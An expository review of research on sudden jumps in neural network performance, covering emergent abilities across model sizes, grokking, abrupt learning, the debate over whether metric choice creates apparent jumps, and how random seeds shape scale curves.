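# Staged learning in neural networks: what shows that a sudden jump reflects real acquisition

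## What counts as a stage, a jump and an acquired ability

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, the network works through examples in batches, and after each batch an algorithm changes the weights slightly to reduce the error. Although each change is tiny, abilities often do not seem to build up gradually. A test score stays flat for a long time and then climbs steeply, sometimes several times in succession. Researchers disagree about whether the climb shows when the network learned something or only when the test began to detect it.

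The pattern appears on two kinds of graph. One has model size on the horizontal axis. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) reports that accuracy on three-digit addition was 1 percent for a language model with 6 billion weights, 8 percent for one with 13 billion and 80 percent for one with 175 billion. Each point is a different network, trained separately, so the graph doesn't show any single network changing.

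The other kind of graph follows a single network as it trains. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small network on half of all possible equations in division modulo 97, which is arithmetic on a clock with 97 hours. The network answered those equations almost perfectly in under 1,000 training steps. On the other half, which it had never seen, it had hardly any success until step 100,000 and came close to perfect only at around step 1,000,000.

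The addition graph is a scale curve, and the division graph is a training curve. On either curve, a jump is a sharp rise after a flat stretch, or plateau, whatever the cause. A stage is an interval marked off by a rise and a plateau. *Understanding the Staged Dynamics of Transformers in Learning Latent Structure* (Saha, Aminmansour and Fyshe, 2025) defines it this way for a network learning the rules of an artificial alchemy game. Acquisition is a lasting change in what a network can do, based on something it has learned.

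### What there is to measure

The most basic measurement is the loss, the error that training reduces. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predicts each token from the ones before it. If it gave the correct token probability *p*, its loss on that token is −log *p*, which is zero when *p* is 1 and grows as *p* shrinks. Loss is usually averaged over a huge number of tokens, so a skill that helps with only a few of them can appear abruptly while the average still looks smooth. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, that for this reason a smooth loss curve is no evidence against sudden changes.

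Researchers find out when something changed by saving copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training and testing each one. To see whether the change would happen at the same point again, they repeat the run with a different seed, the number that fixes random choices such as the starting weights and the order of the data. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) could do both because they used the Pythia language models, which come with 154 checkpoints per run and, at each of the five sizes they used, ten runs from different starting weights.

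Checkpoints also let researchers look inside a network at different points in training. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally. For example, early studies found individual units that tracked quotation marks or brackets. Nearly all language models are transformers, which contain many attention heads, parts that select which earlier tokens to draw information from. After the text A B C A B, a model can predict C if one head records, at each position, which token came just before, and another head uses that record to find the token that followed the earlier B and copy it. Researchers call the copying head an induction head. The two heads form a circuit, a set of parts that jointly carry out an identifiable computation.

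### Three observations under two labels

Papers on staged learning tend to cite three observations side by side, although they come from different experiments.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have. The evidence is a scale curve, with one point for each finished model. In grokking, a network fits its training examples early and generalizes to unseen ones much later, as the network that learned division did. The evidence for grokking is a training curve on which the test score stays flat long after the training score has reached its maximum.

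In abrupt learning, the training loss stays on a plateau and then falls suddenly. Gopalani, Lubana and Hu (2024), in *Abrupt Learning in Transformers*, trained a network to fill in missing entries in tables of numbers whose rows and columns follow a few underlying patterns. After a plateau, the loss dropped to near its best possible value with no change in the training procedure. The network only copied the masked input before the drop, but predicted the missing numbers afterwards. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, later found that the network's attention had been moving towards the right pattern during such plateaus, before the loss fell.

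Each observation needs a different explanation. A network that groks already fits its training data, so the question is why a more general solution arrives, and why so late. In abrupt learning, the network lacks a good solution even to the training data before the jump, and the question is why one is so hard to find. An emergent ability might result from model size itself or from training time. Baherwani and colleagues found that larger Pythia models learned to continue a repeated string earlier in training, on average, than smaller ones, some of which never learned it. A scale curve shows only performance at the end of each run, so an ability that small models would acquire with more training will look like one they cannot acquire.

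The terms "emergence" and "phase transition", both borrowed from outside the field, blur these differences. Wei and colleagues used "emergence" to mean that quantitative changes in a system bring about qualitative changes in its behaviour. They adapted this idea from the researcher Jacob Steinhardt and traced it to "More Is Different", a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson. They also called the qualitative change a phase transition, the physicist's term for events such as the freezing of water, and cited 1987 work by Huberman and Hogg. Neither term specifies which quantity has to change, so both can apply to changes over training time or model size, whether measured by a loss or a benchmark score.

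Papers therefore often apply several of these labels to the same phenomenon. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) presents grokking both as a case of emergence and as a phase transition "from mere memorisation to understanding". *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) covers plateaus in very simple networks, four explanations of grokking, and skills in language models in a single paragraph headed "Plateaus, grokking and emergence". *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks* (2026), a theoretical paper on grokking, cites one paper whose title describes grokking as a first-order phase transition and another whose title refers to a "unified view" of grokking and emergent abilities. Saha and colleagues remark that the literature frequently links staged learning to both. Even careful authors use the terms broadly. Barez and colleagues apply "phase transition"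 to any qualitative shift in behaviour or internal representation, even if it is not discontinuous. Baherwani and colleagues state that abrupt learning is distinct from grokking, but the "emergent capabilities" in their title are jumps within single training runs.

Krakauer and colleagues object to most of this usage. They note that some papers call an ability "emergent" whenever nobody explicitly trained for it, whether or not it appeared suddenly. In physics, emergent properties don't have to appear suddenly. Properties such as pressure are emergent because they give a new, simpler description of a fluid that works well without reference to single molecules. For language models, Krakauer and colleagues would reserve the word for cases in which success at a task is accompanied by new, simplified representations inside the network.

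Calling a jump in a language model "grokking" can lead readers to assume that results from grokking experiments apply to it. Those experiments typically use tiny datasets, many passes over the same examples and strong weight decay. Language models learn under very different conditions, and Barez and colleagues caution that nobody has shown that the quantitative findings carry over.

### Four claims about a jump

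Someone who reports a jump may be making any of four claims:

1. A score jumped.
2. The model can now do something it could not do before.
3. A specific mechanism formed inside the model.
4. That mechanism is why the score jumped.

A score can jump with no new ability behind it. Suppose a task has eight-digit answers and gives credit only when every digit is right. A model that gets each digit right with probability *p*, independently of the others, gets the whole answer right with probability *p*⁸. If *p* rises from 50 to 90 percent in steps of 10 across five model sizes, the score goes from 0.4 to 1.7, 5.8, 17 and 43 percent. The score stays near zero and then climbs steeply, though each model only gets individual digits right somewhat more often than the next smaller one.

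A calculator that is right 43 percent of the time is more useful than one that is right 2 percent of the time, but that difference in usefulness gives no reason to look for something that the network learned at that size and not before.

On six benchmark tasks with jumps, Wei and colleagues found that the loss on the correct answers was already improving among small models whose scores were still close to random. They did not think this fully explained the jumps, since jumps also occur on classification tasks, which don't require a long answer.

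To show that a mechanism formed, researchers have to look inside the network at several checkpoints. The score may jump without a new mechanism, or stay flat while one forms. Barez and colleagues report that in grokked networks, the circuit that generalizes grows gradually during the plateau, while the network still relies on memorized answers.

It is harder still to show that a mechanism caused a jump, because the two may only have coincided at the same checkpoint. Barez and colleagues point out that if disabling the mechanism in the finished model removes the ability, this shows that the finished model needs the mechanism, but not that the ability developed because the mechanism formed. Intervening on the checkpoints around the jump gives stronger evidence. Baherwani and colleagues took attention patterns from the checkpoint just after a jump and inserted them into the one just before,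 which then recovered most of the missing performance. This locates the bottleneck in the attention patterns, at least for fairly simple tasks in models with fewer than a billion weights.

### Rival explanations

Anyone who goes beyond "a score jumped" has to deal with other ways in which the same curve could arise:

- The metric gives no partial credit, so that steady improvement stays invisible until it is nearly complete.
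- The test has too few items to detect a low success rate: on 50 questions, a model that succeeds once in 200 tries will usually score zero.
- Chance between runs decided the result, and the same model with another seed would have failed.
- The model has newly learned the format of the answer, for instance to reply to a multiple-choice question with a single letter, and nothing about the subject.
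- The ability was present but unexpressed, and a different prompt or a little further training would have drawn it out earlier.
- Several gradual changes add up to a sharp one, though none of them is sharp by itself.

These explanations cast doubt on different claims. If the jump came from a coarse metric, a short test or an ability the model already had but didn't show, then the model acquired little at the jump. If the model learned the answer format, it did acquire something, but not the ability that the benchmark's name suggests. If the jump came from chance differences between training runs, the model still acquired the ability, but we can't infer that its size was the cause.

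A real mechanism can develop through gradual changes that add up. Barez and colleagues describe controlled experiments in which many attention heads slowly became induction-like and their contributions summed, so that behaviour changed sharply while no single head did. A search for one part that had suddenly switched on would have found nothing, although the network had learned to do something new. On the long dispute over metrics, they conclude that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not others. They consider it an open question which jumps in behaviour reflect real changes of mechanism.

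### Whether a dangerous ability could appear without warning

Wei and colleagues suggested in 2022 that risks might emerge in the same way as abilities, and gave inadvertent deception and the synthesis of harmful content as examples. If an ability can appear after a small increase in size or training, then testing a smaller model or an earlier checkpoint gives limited assurance about the finished model. The second International AI Safety Report, as quoted in Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published*, calls the acquisition of new capabilities "often difficult to predict, even for developers".

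Even afterwards, it can be hard to agree on whether there was a jump. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (2026), by Anthropic researchers Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, described it as "strikingly capable" at computer security tasks. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) called its skill at turning software flaws into working attacks a "step-change". The UK government's AI Security Institute also saw a step up in its own evaluations, but in a field where performance was already improving rapidly. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) cited sceptics who pointed out that GPT-5.5, from Anthropic's rival OpenAI, was on par with Mythos Preview on a range of cybersecurity benchmarks. These assessments all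 compare performance between models, which does not show whether Mythos contains a mechanism that its predecessors lacked.

The warning we can get before a jump depends on its cause. If the cause is an all-or-nothing metric, a finer metric would have shown the ability growing in smaller models. If the model already had the ability but did not express it, the situation is worse, because the danger was present before the score rose and the earlier reassuring test result was wrong. If chance differences between training runs play a large part, finding one model harmless is weak evidence that an otherwise identical model trained from another seed is harmless too. If a mechanism forms within a short stretch of training, no behavioural test before that stretch will find the ability, so any warning has to come from earlier changes inside the network.

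## Benchmark scores across model sizes

The best-known evidence that abilities appear suddenly is a set of scale curves that Wei and colleagues published in 2022. The curves cover five families of language models: OpenAI's GPT-3, Google's LaMDA and PaLM, and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla. They plot each model's score on a task against the computation used to train it, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), a computer's basic arithmetic steps. Most of the tasks used few-shot prompting, where the input gives a few solved examples before a new question and the weights stay fixed. An ability counted as emergent if scores stayed close to random guessing up to some scale and then rose well above chance.

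The scale at which scores jumped varied widely. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, GPT-3 models scored near zero until the one with 13 billion weights, trained with about 2 × 10²² FLOPs. LaMDA models needed 68 billion weights and about 10²³ FLOPs. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models from three families did no better than guessing at around 10 billion weights, and far better at 70 to 280 billion. On Word in Context, a test of word meaning, even the largest GPT-3 and Chinchilla models did no better than chance. GPT-3's developers suspected that the model's architecture or training objective was the cause and suggested a different design. Google's PaLM later beat chance without that redesign, at 540 billion weights and 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOPs.

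Many of the curves came from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks that some 450 researchers compiled, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* (2024). Two members of Wei and colleagues' team sorted 210 of these tasks by hand and labelled a task "emergent" only when both confidently agreed. They admitted that deciding what counts as "near-random" takes judgement, but argued that choosing a numerical cut-off would have taken the same judgement. Forty tasks fitted no category, some because they had too few questions to give a stable score. The team found no clear pattern in which kinds of task jumped. Arithmetic, the source of some of the earliest examples, had a fairly low share of emergent tasks.

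BIG-Bench's creators had proposed a number for the same purpose, called breakthroughness. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) gives the formula. Put the models in order of size and write *y*ᵢ for the score of the *i*-th one. Then

*B* = *I* / √( median of (*y*ᵢ₊₁ − *y*ᵢ)² )

Here *I* is the highest score minus the lowest, made negative if the highest-scoring model is smaller than the lowest-scoring one. The denominator is the size of a typical step from one model to the next. Suppose five models score 1, 2, 3, 5 and 60 percent. The range is 59, and the squared steps are 1, 1, 4 and 3,025, with a median of 2.5. Dividing 59 by the square root of 2.5 gives a *B* of about 37. Five models that climb evenly from 1 to 60 percent get a *B* of 4. Linearity, a companion score, uses the mean instead of the median, so a single huge step inflates the denominator. It is 2.1 for the first five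 models and 4 for the second five.

Breakthroughness describes only the shape of a curve, and it can do so only when there are several model sizes. PaLM came in three sizes, which gives two steps between sizes. Breakthroughness uses a median where linearity uses a mean, and the median and mean of two numbers are equal, so the two measures are identical for PaLM whatever the curve looks like.

Wei and colleagues wrote that there were few compelling explanations for the jumps, but they offered some intuitions. A task that requires a chain of reasoning steps may need a network with enough layers to carry them out, and factual questions may need enough weights to store the facts. They also thought the thresholds could change. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, PaLM with 62 billion weights beat chance, while LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion did not, though both were trained with more computation.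 Wei and colleagues suggested better training data as one reason. A later model supports this. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) noted in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* that LLaMA with 13 billion weights could outperform the largest GPT-3 on MMLU, thanks to more training text and better filtering of it.

They had also considered whether the metric caused the jumps. On three tasks with written answers, they tried every measure BIG-Bench supplied, including several that give partial credit, and the scores still jumped. They concluded that all-or-nothing grading was at best an incomplete explanation.

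### How steady improvement can produce a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the metric explained far more than that. They started from scaling laws, the observation that a language model's loss falls smoothly as the model grows. For illustration, they assumed that the loss per token follows a power law in the number of weights *N*:

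loss = (*N*/*c*)⁻ᵃ

where *c* and *a* are positive constants. Since the loss is −log *p*, the probability of the correct token is

*p* = exp(−(*N*/*c*)⁻ᵃ)

which climbs smoothly towards 1 as *N* grows. If the grader accepts only a perfect match, the accuracy on an answer of *L* tokens is *p*ᴸ, as in the earlier example of eight-digit answers. The grader could instead count how many tokens someone would have to change, add or delete to correct the answer. This count is the token edit distance, and its expected value is roughly *L*(1 − *p*). For a five-token answer the two measures behave very differently:

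| Probability *p* of each correct token | Exact-match accuracy, *p*⁵ | Expected errors, 5(1 − *p*) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.17 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.5 |

Each row has one fewer error than the row above. The first reduction raises accuracy by 14 percentage points and the second by 42.

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged that errors on different tokens are not independent and that error rates are not constant. They defended the model by arguing that its curves resemble the published ones.

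Under this formula, accuracy equals exp(−*L*(*N*/*c*)⁻ᵃ). Scale curves usually plot model size on a logarithmic axis, where a larger *L* shifts the whole curve to the right without changing its shape, so the rise is no steeper. If *a* were 0.5, reaching any given accuracy on a five-token answer would take a model 25 times as large as on a one-token answer. Longer answers therefore move the flat beginning of the curve into the range of sizes that companies have actually trained.

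Small test sets make the flat part of the curve look even flatter. A model with a true accuracy of 0.1 percent will score zero on 100 questions about 90 percent of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90). A tester would need about 3,000 questions to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one correct answer.

Multiple-choice questions need separate treatment because the answer is often a single letter. The usual grade is 1 if the model gives the correct option more probability than any other and 0 otherwise, so a tiny shift in probability can change the grade. Schaeffer and colleagues proposed the Brier score as a continuous alternative. It adds up the squared differences between the model's probability for each option and the ideal probability, which is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the rest. Lower scores are better.

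### Three tests of the explanation

Schaeffer and colleagues first had GPT-3 models multiply pairs of two-digit numbers and add pairs of four-digit numbers. With exact-match grading, accuracy on answers of four or five digits jumped with model size. When they graded the same outputs by edit distance, performance improved steadily. They then generated more test questions and found that even the smallest model scored above chance under exact match. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as expected if a model gets each token right independently with probability *p*, and so gets all *L* tokens right with probability *p*ᴸ.

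Because the outputs stayed the same and only the grading changed, this is good evidence that the smaller models differed in ways that exact match did not measure, but weaker evidence that nothing new appeared in the larger ones. OpenAI offered outsiders only four model sizes at the time, with none between 6.7 and 175 billion weights, and a line fitted to four points can miss a bend. Edit distance also averages over digits of unequal difficulty. A model might find the last digit of a product by a shortcut but have no method for the middle digits. If a larger model acquired one, the average number of errors would fall by only a digit or two.

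"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" used the published BIG-Bench results for its second test. It applied the breakthroughness formula, which it called an emergence score, and found possible jumps under at most 5 of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics. In a list of cases that Wei had labelled by hand, more than 92 percent appeared under two metrics, exact match and the multiple-choice grade. The paper argues that a real change in a model should be visible under any reasonable metric. However, the 92 percent is hard to interpret without knowing what share of BIG-Bench tasks used those two metrics. If most did, most jumps would appear under them in any case. Regrading individual tasks gives more direct evidence. Where LaMDA models had jumped under the multiple-choice grade, the jump disappeared under the Brier score.

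The third test created jumps where nobody had reported any. Small image networks called autoencoders, which compress a picture and reconstruct it, made steadily smaller errors as they grew. Schaeffer and colleagues replaced the average error with the share of pictures whose error fell below a chosen cut-off, and the curve jumped. They got a similar result with networks that classify handwritten characters when credit was given only if every character in a group was right. In AIhub's interview *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage?* (2024), Miranda compared this to an intervention, since the team changed only the metric and a jump followed. The experiment establishes that a metric can produce a jump by itself, but evidence on whether metrics produced the jumps in language models has to come from the first two tests.

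Schaeffer and colleagues also warned that anyone who searches so many benchmark curves for a striking shape will find some by chance. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics per task and about 10 model families, which makes some 88,000 combinations (the paper gives the product as about a million).

### Replies

Wei answered the critics in a blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. He granted that some jumps become smooth under another metric, but thought this mattered little because exact match is often what people want. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38 and has no use for 37. Miranda disagreed in the AIhub interview, arguing that a pupil who forgets to carry a one still gets some credit because one slip doesn't show that they can't do arithmetic.

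Usefulness doesn't matter to the question of acquisition, and partial credit helps answer it only if the credit tracks parts of the procedure. When a pupil's only mistake is forgetting to carry, the answer shows that the pupil knows the rest of the method. Edit distance ignores the cause of an error, so if every digit is one token, 98 and 37 are equally close to 38.

Wei's other examples are stronger evidence against the mirage explanation. In one BIG-Bench task, models convert text from the phonetic alphabet into ordinary spelling, or the reverse. The loss on this task is continuous, not all-or-nothing, yet Wei pointed to a large kink in it at the model size where the score jumped. He also cited tasks on which performance gets worse over several model sizes and then rises sharply. A metric that depends only on the probability of the right answer, and rises with it, cannot turn steady improvement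 into a fall followed by a rise, but a multiple-choice score can because it also depends on the wrong options. If a tempting wrong answer gains probability faster than the right one for a while and then falls behind, accuracy will drop and recover even though both probabilities changed smoothly.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak accepted the mathematics but questioned the conclusion. In *Emergent abilities and grokking* (Windows on Theory), he compared a model to an athlete training to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height of the athlete's jump grows gradually, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. He argued that many real tasks are like the hurdle because a long piece of reasoning fails if any one step goes badly wrong. If each step is right 95 percent of the time, a 100-step solution succeeds 0.6 percent of the time. The success rate rises to 37 percent when per-step accuracy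 is 99 percent, and to 90 percent when it is 99.9 percent. Barak added that we may not know how to break a task into such steps before we have solved it, in which case a smoothly improving quantity exists but nobody knows to measure it.

His argument supports the practical importance of jumps, but it doesn't show that the model learned anything new at the jump. Single steps may have become more reliable through many small improvements. But going from 95 to 99.9 percent reliability cuts the error rate fiftyfold, which looks like a small change when *p* is plotted on a linear axis.

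Rescaling the vertical axis can turn any scores that rise with model size, however abruptly, into a straight line or a step. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* therefore argues against using a curve's steepness to decide whether an ability is emergent, and focuses instead on what a metric means for mastery of the task. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) raises the related question of whether an ability should still count as emergent if it jumps under a coarse metric but grows continuously under a finer one.

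Edit distance uses information in the outputs that exact match discards, so Schaeffer and colleagues did more than rescale an axis when they switched to it. But the objection that they only rescaled it suggests a better test than smoothness, which is whether small models all score at chance on a measure that retains the relevant information. If they do, no rescaling will show improvement among them, because rescaling can stretch or shrink differences between scores but cannot create a difference between equal ones.

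### Tasks on which models stay at chance

Du and colleagues looked for flat stretches of this kind. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion weights on up to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text, saved a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens, and tested the checkpoints on 12 benchmarks. They plotted the scores against pretraining loss, the average loss on the general text a model learns from, instead of model size. Models of different sizes then fell on the same curve, so a small model that had trained for long enough performed like a larger one with the same loss.

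Scores on eight of the benchmarks improved from the beginning. Scores on the other four (MMLU, a Chinese exam called C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems) stayed at chance until the loss had fallen to about 2.2, then began to climb. Based on these results, Du and colleagues proposed redefining an emergent ability as one that models with higher pretraining loss lack and models with lower loss have.

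Du and colleagues then checked MMLU and C-Eval with continuous measures. The average probability of the correct option stayed flat and began to rise at the same loss as accuracy did. The Brier score had already been improving before that point, as the mirage explanation would suggest, but they showed how it could improve without the model learning anything about the questions. If four options are equally often correct, a model that ignores the question and always puts all its probability on option A has an average Brier score of 1.5. A model that ignores the question and gives each option 25 percent scores 0.75. Switching from the first strategy to the second halves the score, so only a score below 0.75 shows that the model has learned something about the questions.

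Du and colleagues calculated the scores that guessing would get on the four tasks where LaMDA's jumps had disappeared under the Brier score, and concluded that only the largest model beat them. If so, the smooth curve mostly reflects models becoming less confident in their guesses. Their conclusion assumes that the plotted scores were scaled in a particular way, which they inferred because one value otherwise looked too low.

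The same caution applies to the loss on correct answers, which had improved before the jump on all six tasks that Wei and colleagues examined. On the three multiple-choice tasks, the loss on wrong answers fell as well, and the two losses separated only around the model size at which accuracy rose. Up to that size, larger models gave every option a higher probability but were no better at choosing between them.

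Du and colleagues' result on MMLU therefore holds up against the main objections. The measure was continuous, and with 14,042 questions the standard error of an accuracy near 25 percent is about 0.4 percentage points, so a small test set can't explain the plateau. The curve has a corner, after which performance climbs gradually rather than leaping. For GSM8K, Du and colleagues reported only exact match on problems that take several steps, which is the situation in which Schaeffer and colleagues' formula predicts a misleading plateau.

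The corner also doesn't show what the models learned there. They may partly have learned to answer with the right letter, although scores on RACE, a reading test with a similar multiple-choice format, improved from the start. Du and colleagues attribute the difference to difficulty. The value of 2.2 applies only to their text and tokenization. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) found a similar pattern in another setting, where models of different sizes learned to resume and continue sequences from earlier in their input. Larger models learned this after fewer training examples, but the abilities appeared at similar losses across model sizes, one at about 0.065 and another at just over 0.1. In one comparison, the smallest model made the transition at a loss about 0.02 higher than the others.

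Barez and colleagues give several reasons for thinking that metrics cannot explain every jump. These include Du's result and, within single training runs, sharp changes in the loss on individual examples and in internal representations.

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) tracked individual questions from 12 multiple-choice benchmarks across five families of models. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the log probability of the correct answer among everything the model could have written had a correlation above 0.75 with training computation for about 90 percent of the questions. For the correct answer's share of the probability given to the listed options, only about 40 percent of the questions had a correlation that strong. Converting the shares into right-or-wrong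 grades weakened the relationship further.

Whether a model gets a multiple-choice question right depends on how it distributes probability among the wrong options, as well as on the probability it gives the correct one. Suppose a model gives the correct one of four answers a probability of 0.4. It is right if it spreads the other 0.6 evenly, since each wrong option then gets 0.2, but wrong if it puts the whole 0.6 on one of them. Shifts in probability between wrong options do not cancel out when averaged over many questions.

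The Brier score did not restore the lost relationship, because it also depends on the wrong options. In 2023, switching to the Brier score had been one of the main demonstrations that jumps disappear. The later result doesn't contradict this, because a curve can look smooth on average while results on single questions are erratic, but it limits what a smooth average can establish. On a multiple-choice test, "the underlying ability" could mean the probability of the right answer or its margin over the most probable wrong answer, and one can grow without the other.

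### What the mirage paper showed and what people took from it

Schaeffer and colleagues were more cautious in their paper than in its title, though not throughout. They stated that they were not claiming that language models cannot have emergent abilities, only that the cases reported so far were likely products of the analysis. Elsewhere in the paper, they wrote that the choice of metric was "likely wholly responsible". They directly regraded two arithmetic tasks and a handful of BIG-Bench tasks.

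The paper won one of two main outstanding-paper awards at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference (Globerson, Saenko and colleagues, *Announcing the NeurIPS 2023 Paper Awards*, 2023). Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI had already announced the work under the headline *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), which stated as fact what the paper's title had posed as a question. The article said that people need not worry about creating artificial general intelligence by accident, and quoted Schaeffer: "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming." Quanta Magazine's subheading was closer to the paper, reporting that the abilities "develop gradually and predictably, depending on how you measure them". Another article, *Why Science Fiction Scenarios of AI's Emergent Behavior Are Likely to Remain Fictional*, mentioned the paper and confidently predicted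 that we would notice a dangerous AI well in advance and have plenty of time to stop it.

The experiments don't support that reassurance. Schaeffer and colleagues regraded outputs on tasks already known to show sudden jumps. To predict a dangerous ability, someone would have to choose the right task and a suitably fine metric beforehand, and then extrapolate correctly. Wei replied that he had seen no substantial evidence that smooth metrics could predict exact-match or multiple-choice scores. Schaeffer and colleagues did not attempt forecasting, which has its own literature.

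Some recent papers still simplify the mirage argument and Wei's survey. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) says the mirage argument "might be" true, but then presents as a finding that token probabilities follow a smooth, predictable power law. In the original derivation, the power law was an illustrative assumption. *Emergence* (2025), which counts more than 5,500 citations of Wei's survey, credits it with making the idea of a phase transition "concrete and rigorous". That description is too strong, because two people made the survey's classification by eye.

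Part of the public disagreement came from the word "emergent". *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, an explainer from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes sudden, unpredictable rises with scale from an older, broader sense in which everything a neural network can do is emergent, because its abilities are "discovered, not designed". Evidence that an ability grew gradually counts only against claims of a sudden rise. An ability that grew slowly can still surprise developers if nobody was testing for it.

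### One finished network per point

A scale curve can show that one finished model does something that another, tested in the same way, does not. If the test is large and the better model scores clearly above chance, it must have acquired something during training that helps with the test. The curve doesn't show when the model acquired this, or whether it did so all at once.

The flat part of a curve of score against model size is weak evidence that small models cannot do a task. In Du and colleagues' experiments, models with 1.5 billion weights stayed near chance on MMLU when trained on 500 billion tokens or fewer. A model of the same size in the 3-trillion-token run rose above chance once its loss was low enough, following the same curve of score against loss as the larger models. From the short runs alone, it would have seemed that models of this size cannot do the task.

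Models along the horizontal axis sometimes differ in the amount of training text as well as in size. The GPT-3 models all trained on 300 billion tokens, but Wei and colleagues list different amounts for the LaMDA models. The one with 29 billion weights trained on 132 billion tokens, and the next larger one, with about 69 billion weights, trained on 292 billion. LaMDA's jump in arithmetic occurred between these two models, so the extra weights and the extra text are equally plausible causes. Chinchilla's two largest models differ even more, having trained on 199 billion and 1.34 trillion tokens.

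The gaps in size between models also make it hard to tell how sudden a jump is. The Gopher series goes from 7 billion weights directly to 280 billion, with about 43 times the training computation, and its jump on MMLU falls entirely within that gap. Wei conceded that a denser series of models might well show a smooth rise, but argued that no one could have predicted it from the flat scores below the threshold. Even if the rise was unpredictable, the ability could have arrived within a narrow range of sizes or grown steadily across the fortyfold increase in computation.

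*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that averaging scores across easy and hard questions can also produce an apparent threshold, even when the score for each group changes more smoothly. It recommends separating the questions by difficulty, changing the metric and the prompt, and looking inside the network for quantities that change before the score does.

Regrading cannot make up for the lack of repeated runs. Companies rarely train the same large model twice, so each point on these curves usually represents a single seed. If some runs at a given size would succeed and others would fail, a curve with one run per size can jump between two neighbouring models by chance.

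## Repeated training runs with different random seeds

Suppose a skill has no threshold, and the chance that a training run acquires it rises with model size, from 20 percent at the smallest of four sizes to 40, 60 and 80 percent at the others. If someone trains one model of each size, there is a 54 percent chance that every model will fail up to some size and every larger one will succeed. A real threshold would produce the same pattern. Repeating the runs with new seeds can distinguish the two cases, because an apparent threshold produced by chance would often move, while a real one would stay at the same size.

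Using the same seed at every size doesn't solve the problem. A seed fixes a sequence of random numbers, but networks of different sizes use those numbers to fill different sets of weights, so their starting points are effectively unrelated.

### Counting and addition with hundreds of seeds

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers hundreds of times to see the full range of outcomes at each size. They published the work as *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities* and revised it in February 2026 as *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. They made the networks larger either by adding layers or by adding attention heads to each layer.

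In the counting task, a network receives two numbers and has to write out every number from the first to the second. Training sequences were at most 30 long, and test sequences were 60 long. In the addition task, the network writes the answer with the units first, and labels on the digits show which ones line up. The maximum length was 35 in training and 40 in the test. Both tests measure whether a network can handle longer problems than it has seen, and an answer counts only if all of it is right. There were 250 counting runs and 200 addition runs for each network size.

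At many sizes the scores formed two clusters, one low and one high. Zhao and colleagues then calculated the breakthroughness and linearity of each seed's scale curve separately. On counting, seed 93 had the most abrupt curve and seed 205 the most even one, although both used the same training data and settings. A researcher would have reported an emergent ability after training only seed 93, but steady progress after training only seed 205. These are the two extremes out of 250 seeds, so they show how much the seed can change a curve, but not how often it changes one that much.

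### How a gradual change in the odds produces a jump

Suppose that successful runs score 0.90, failed runs score 0.05, and a run succeeds with probability *q*. The average score over many runs is

mean = 0.90*q* + 0.05(1 − *q*)

If a larger model raises *q* from 0.4 to 0.6, the mean score rises from 0.39 to 0.56. The most common score jumps from 0.05 to 0.90, because most runs fail at the smaller size and most succeed at the larger one. The median jumps by the same amount, so training several models per size and reporting the median would not remove the jump. Averaging a few runs would also be unreliable, because the difference between 0.39 and 0.56 is twice its standard error only with about 50 runs at each size.

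In the addition results, the most common score rose sharply at a certain network size, while the mean rose more evenly. Zhao and colleagues counted a run as successful if its accuracy was above 20 percent. With one exception, both the share of successful runs and their average score increased gradually as the networks grew.

On the counting task, the mean score fell over a range of sizes as the networks got wider, then recovered. The mean fell because fewer runs succeeded. The successful runs, here those above 50 percent accuracy, kept improving with width. With only one run per size, a researcher could easily have concluded that wider networks are worse at counting.

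### The smallest network that can succeed

The exception in the addition results was the step from two layers to three. Below three layers, the scores formed a single cluster of failures. At three layers, a second cluster with high scores appeared, with no intermediate size at which all runs were slightly better. The same change occurred between one attention head per layer and two. Zhao and colleagues measured these changes with the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly the least amount of shifting needed to turn one histogram into another. The distance to the largest network's results dropped sharply when the second cluster appeared, at a size well below the one at which most runs succeeded.

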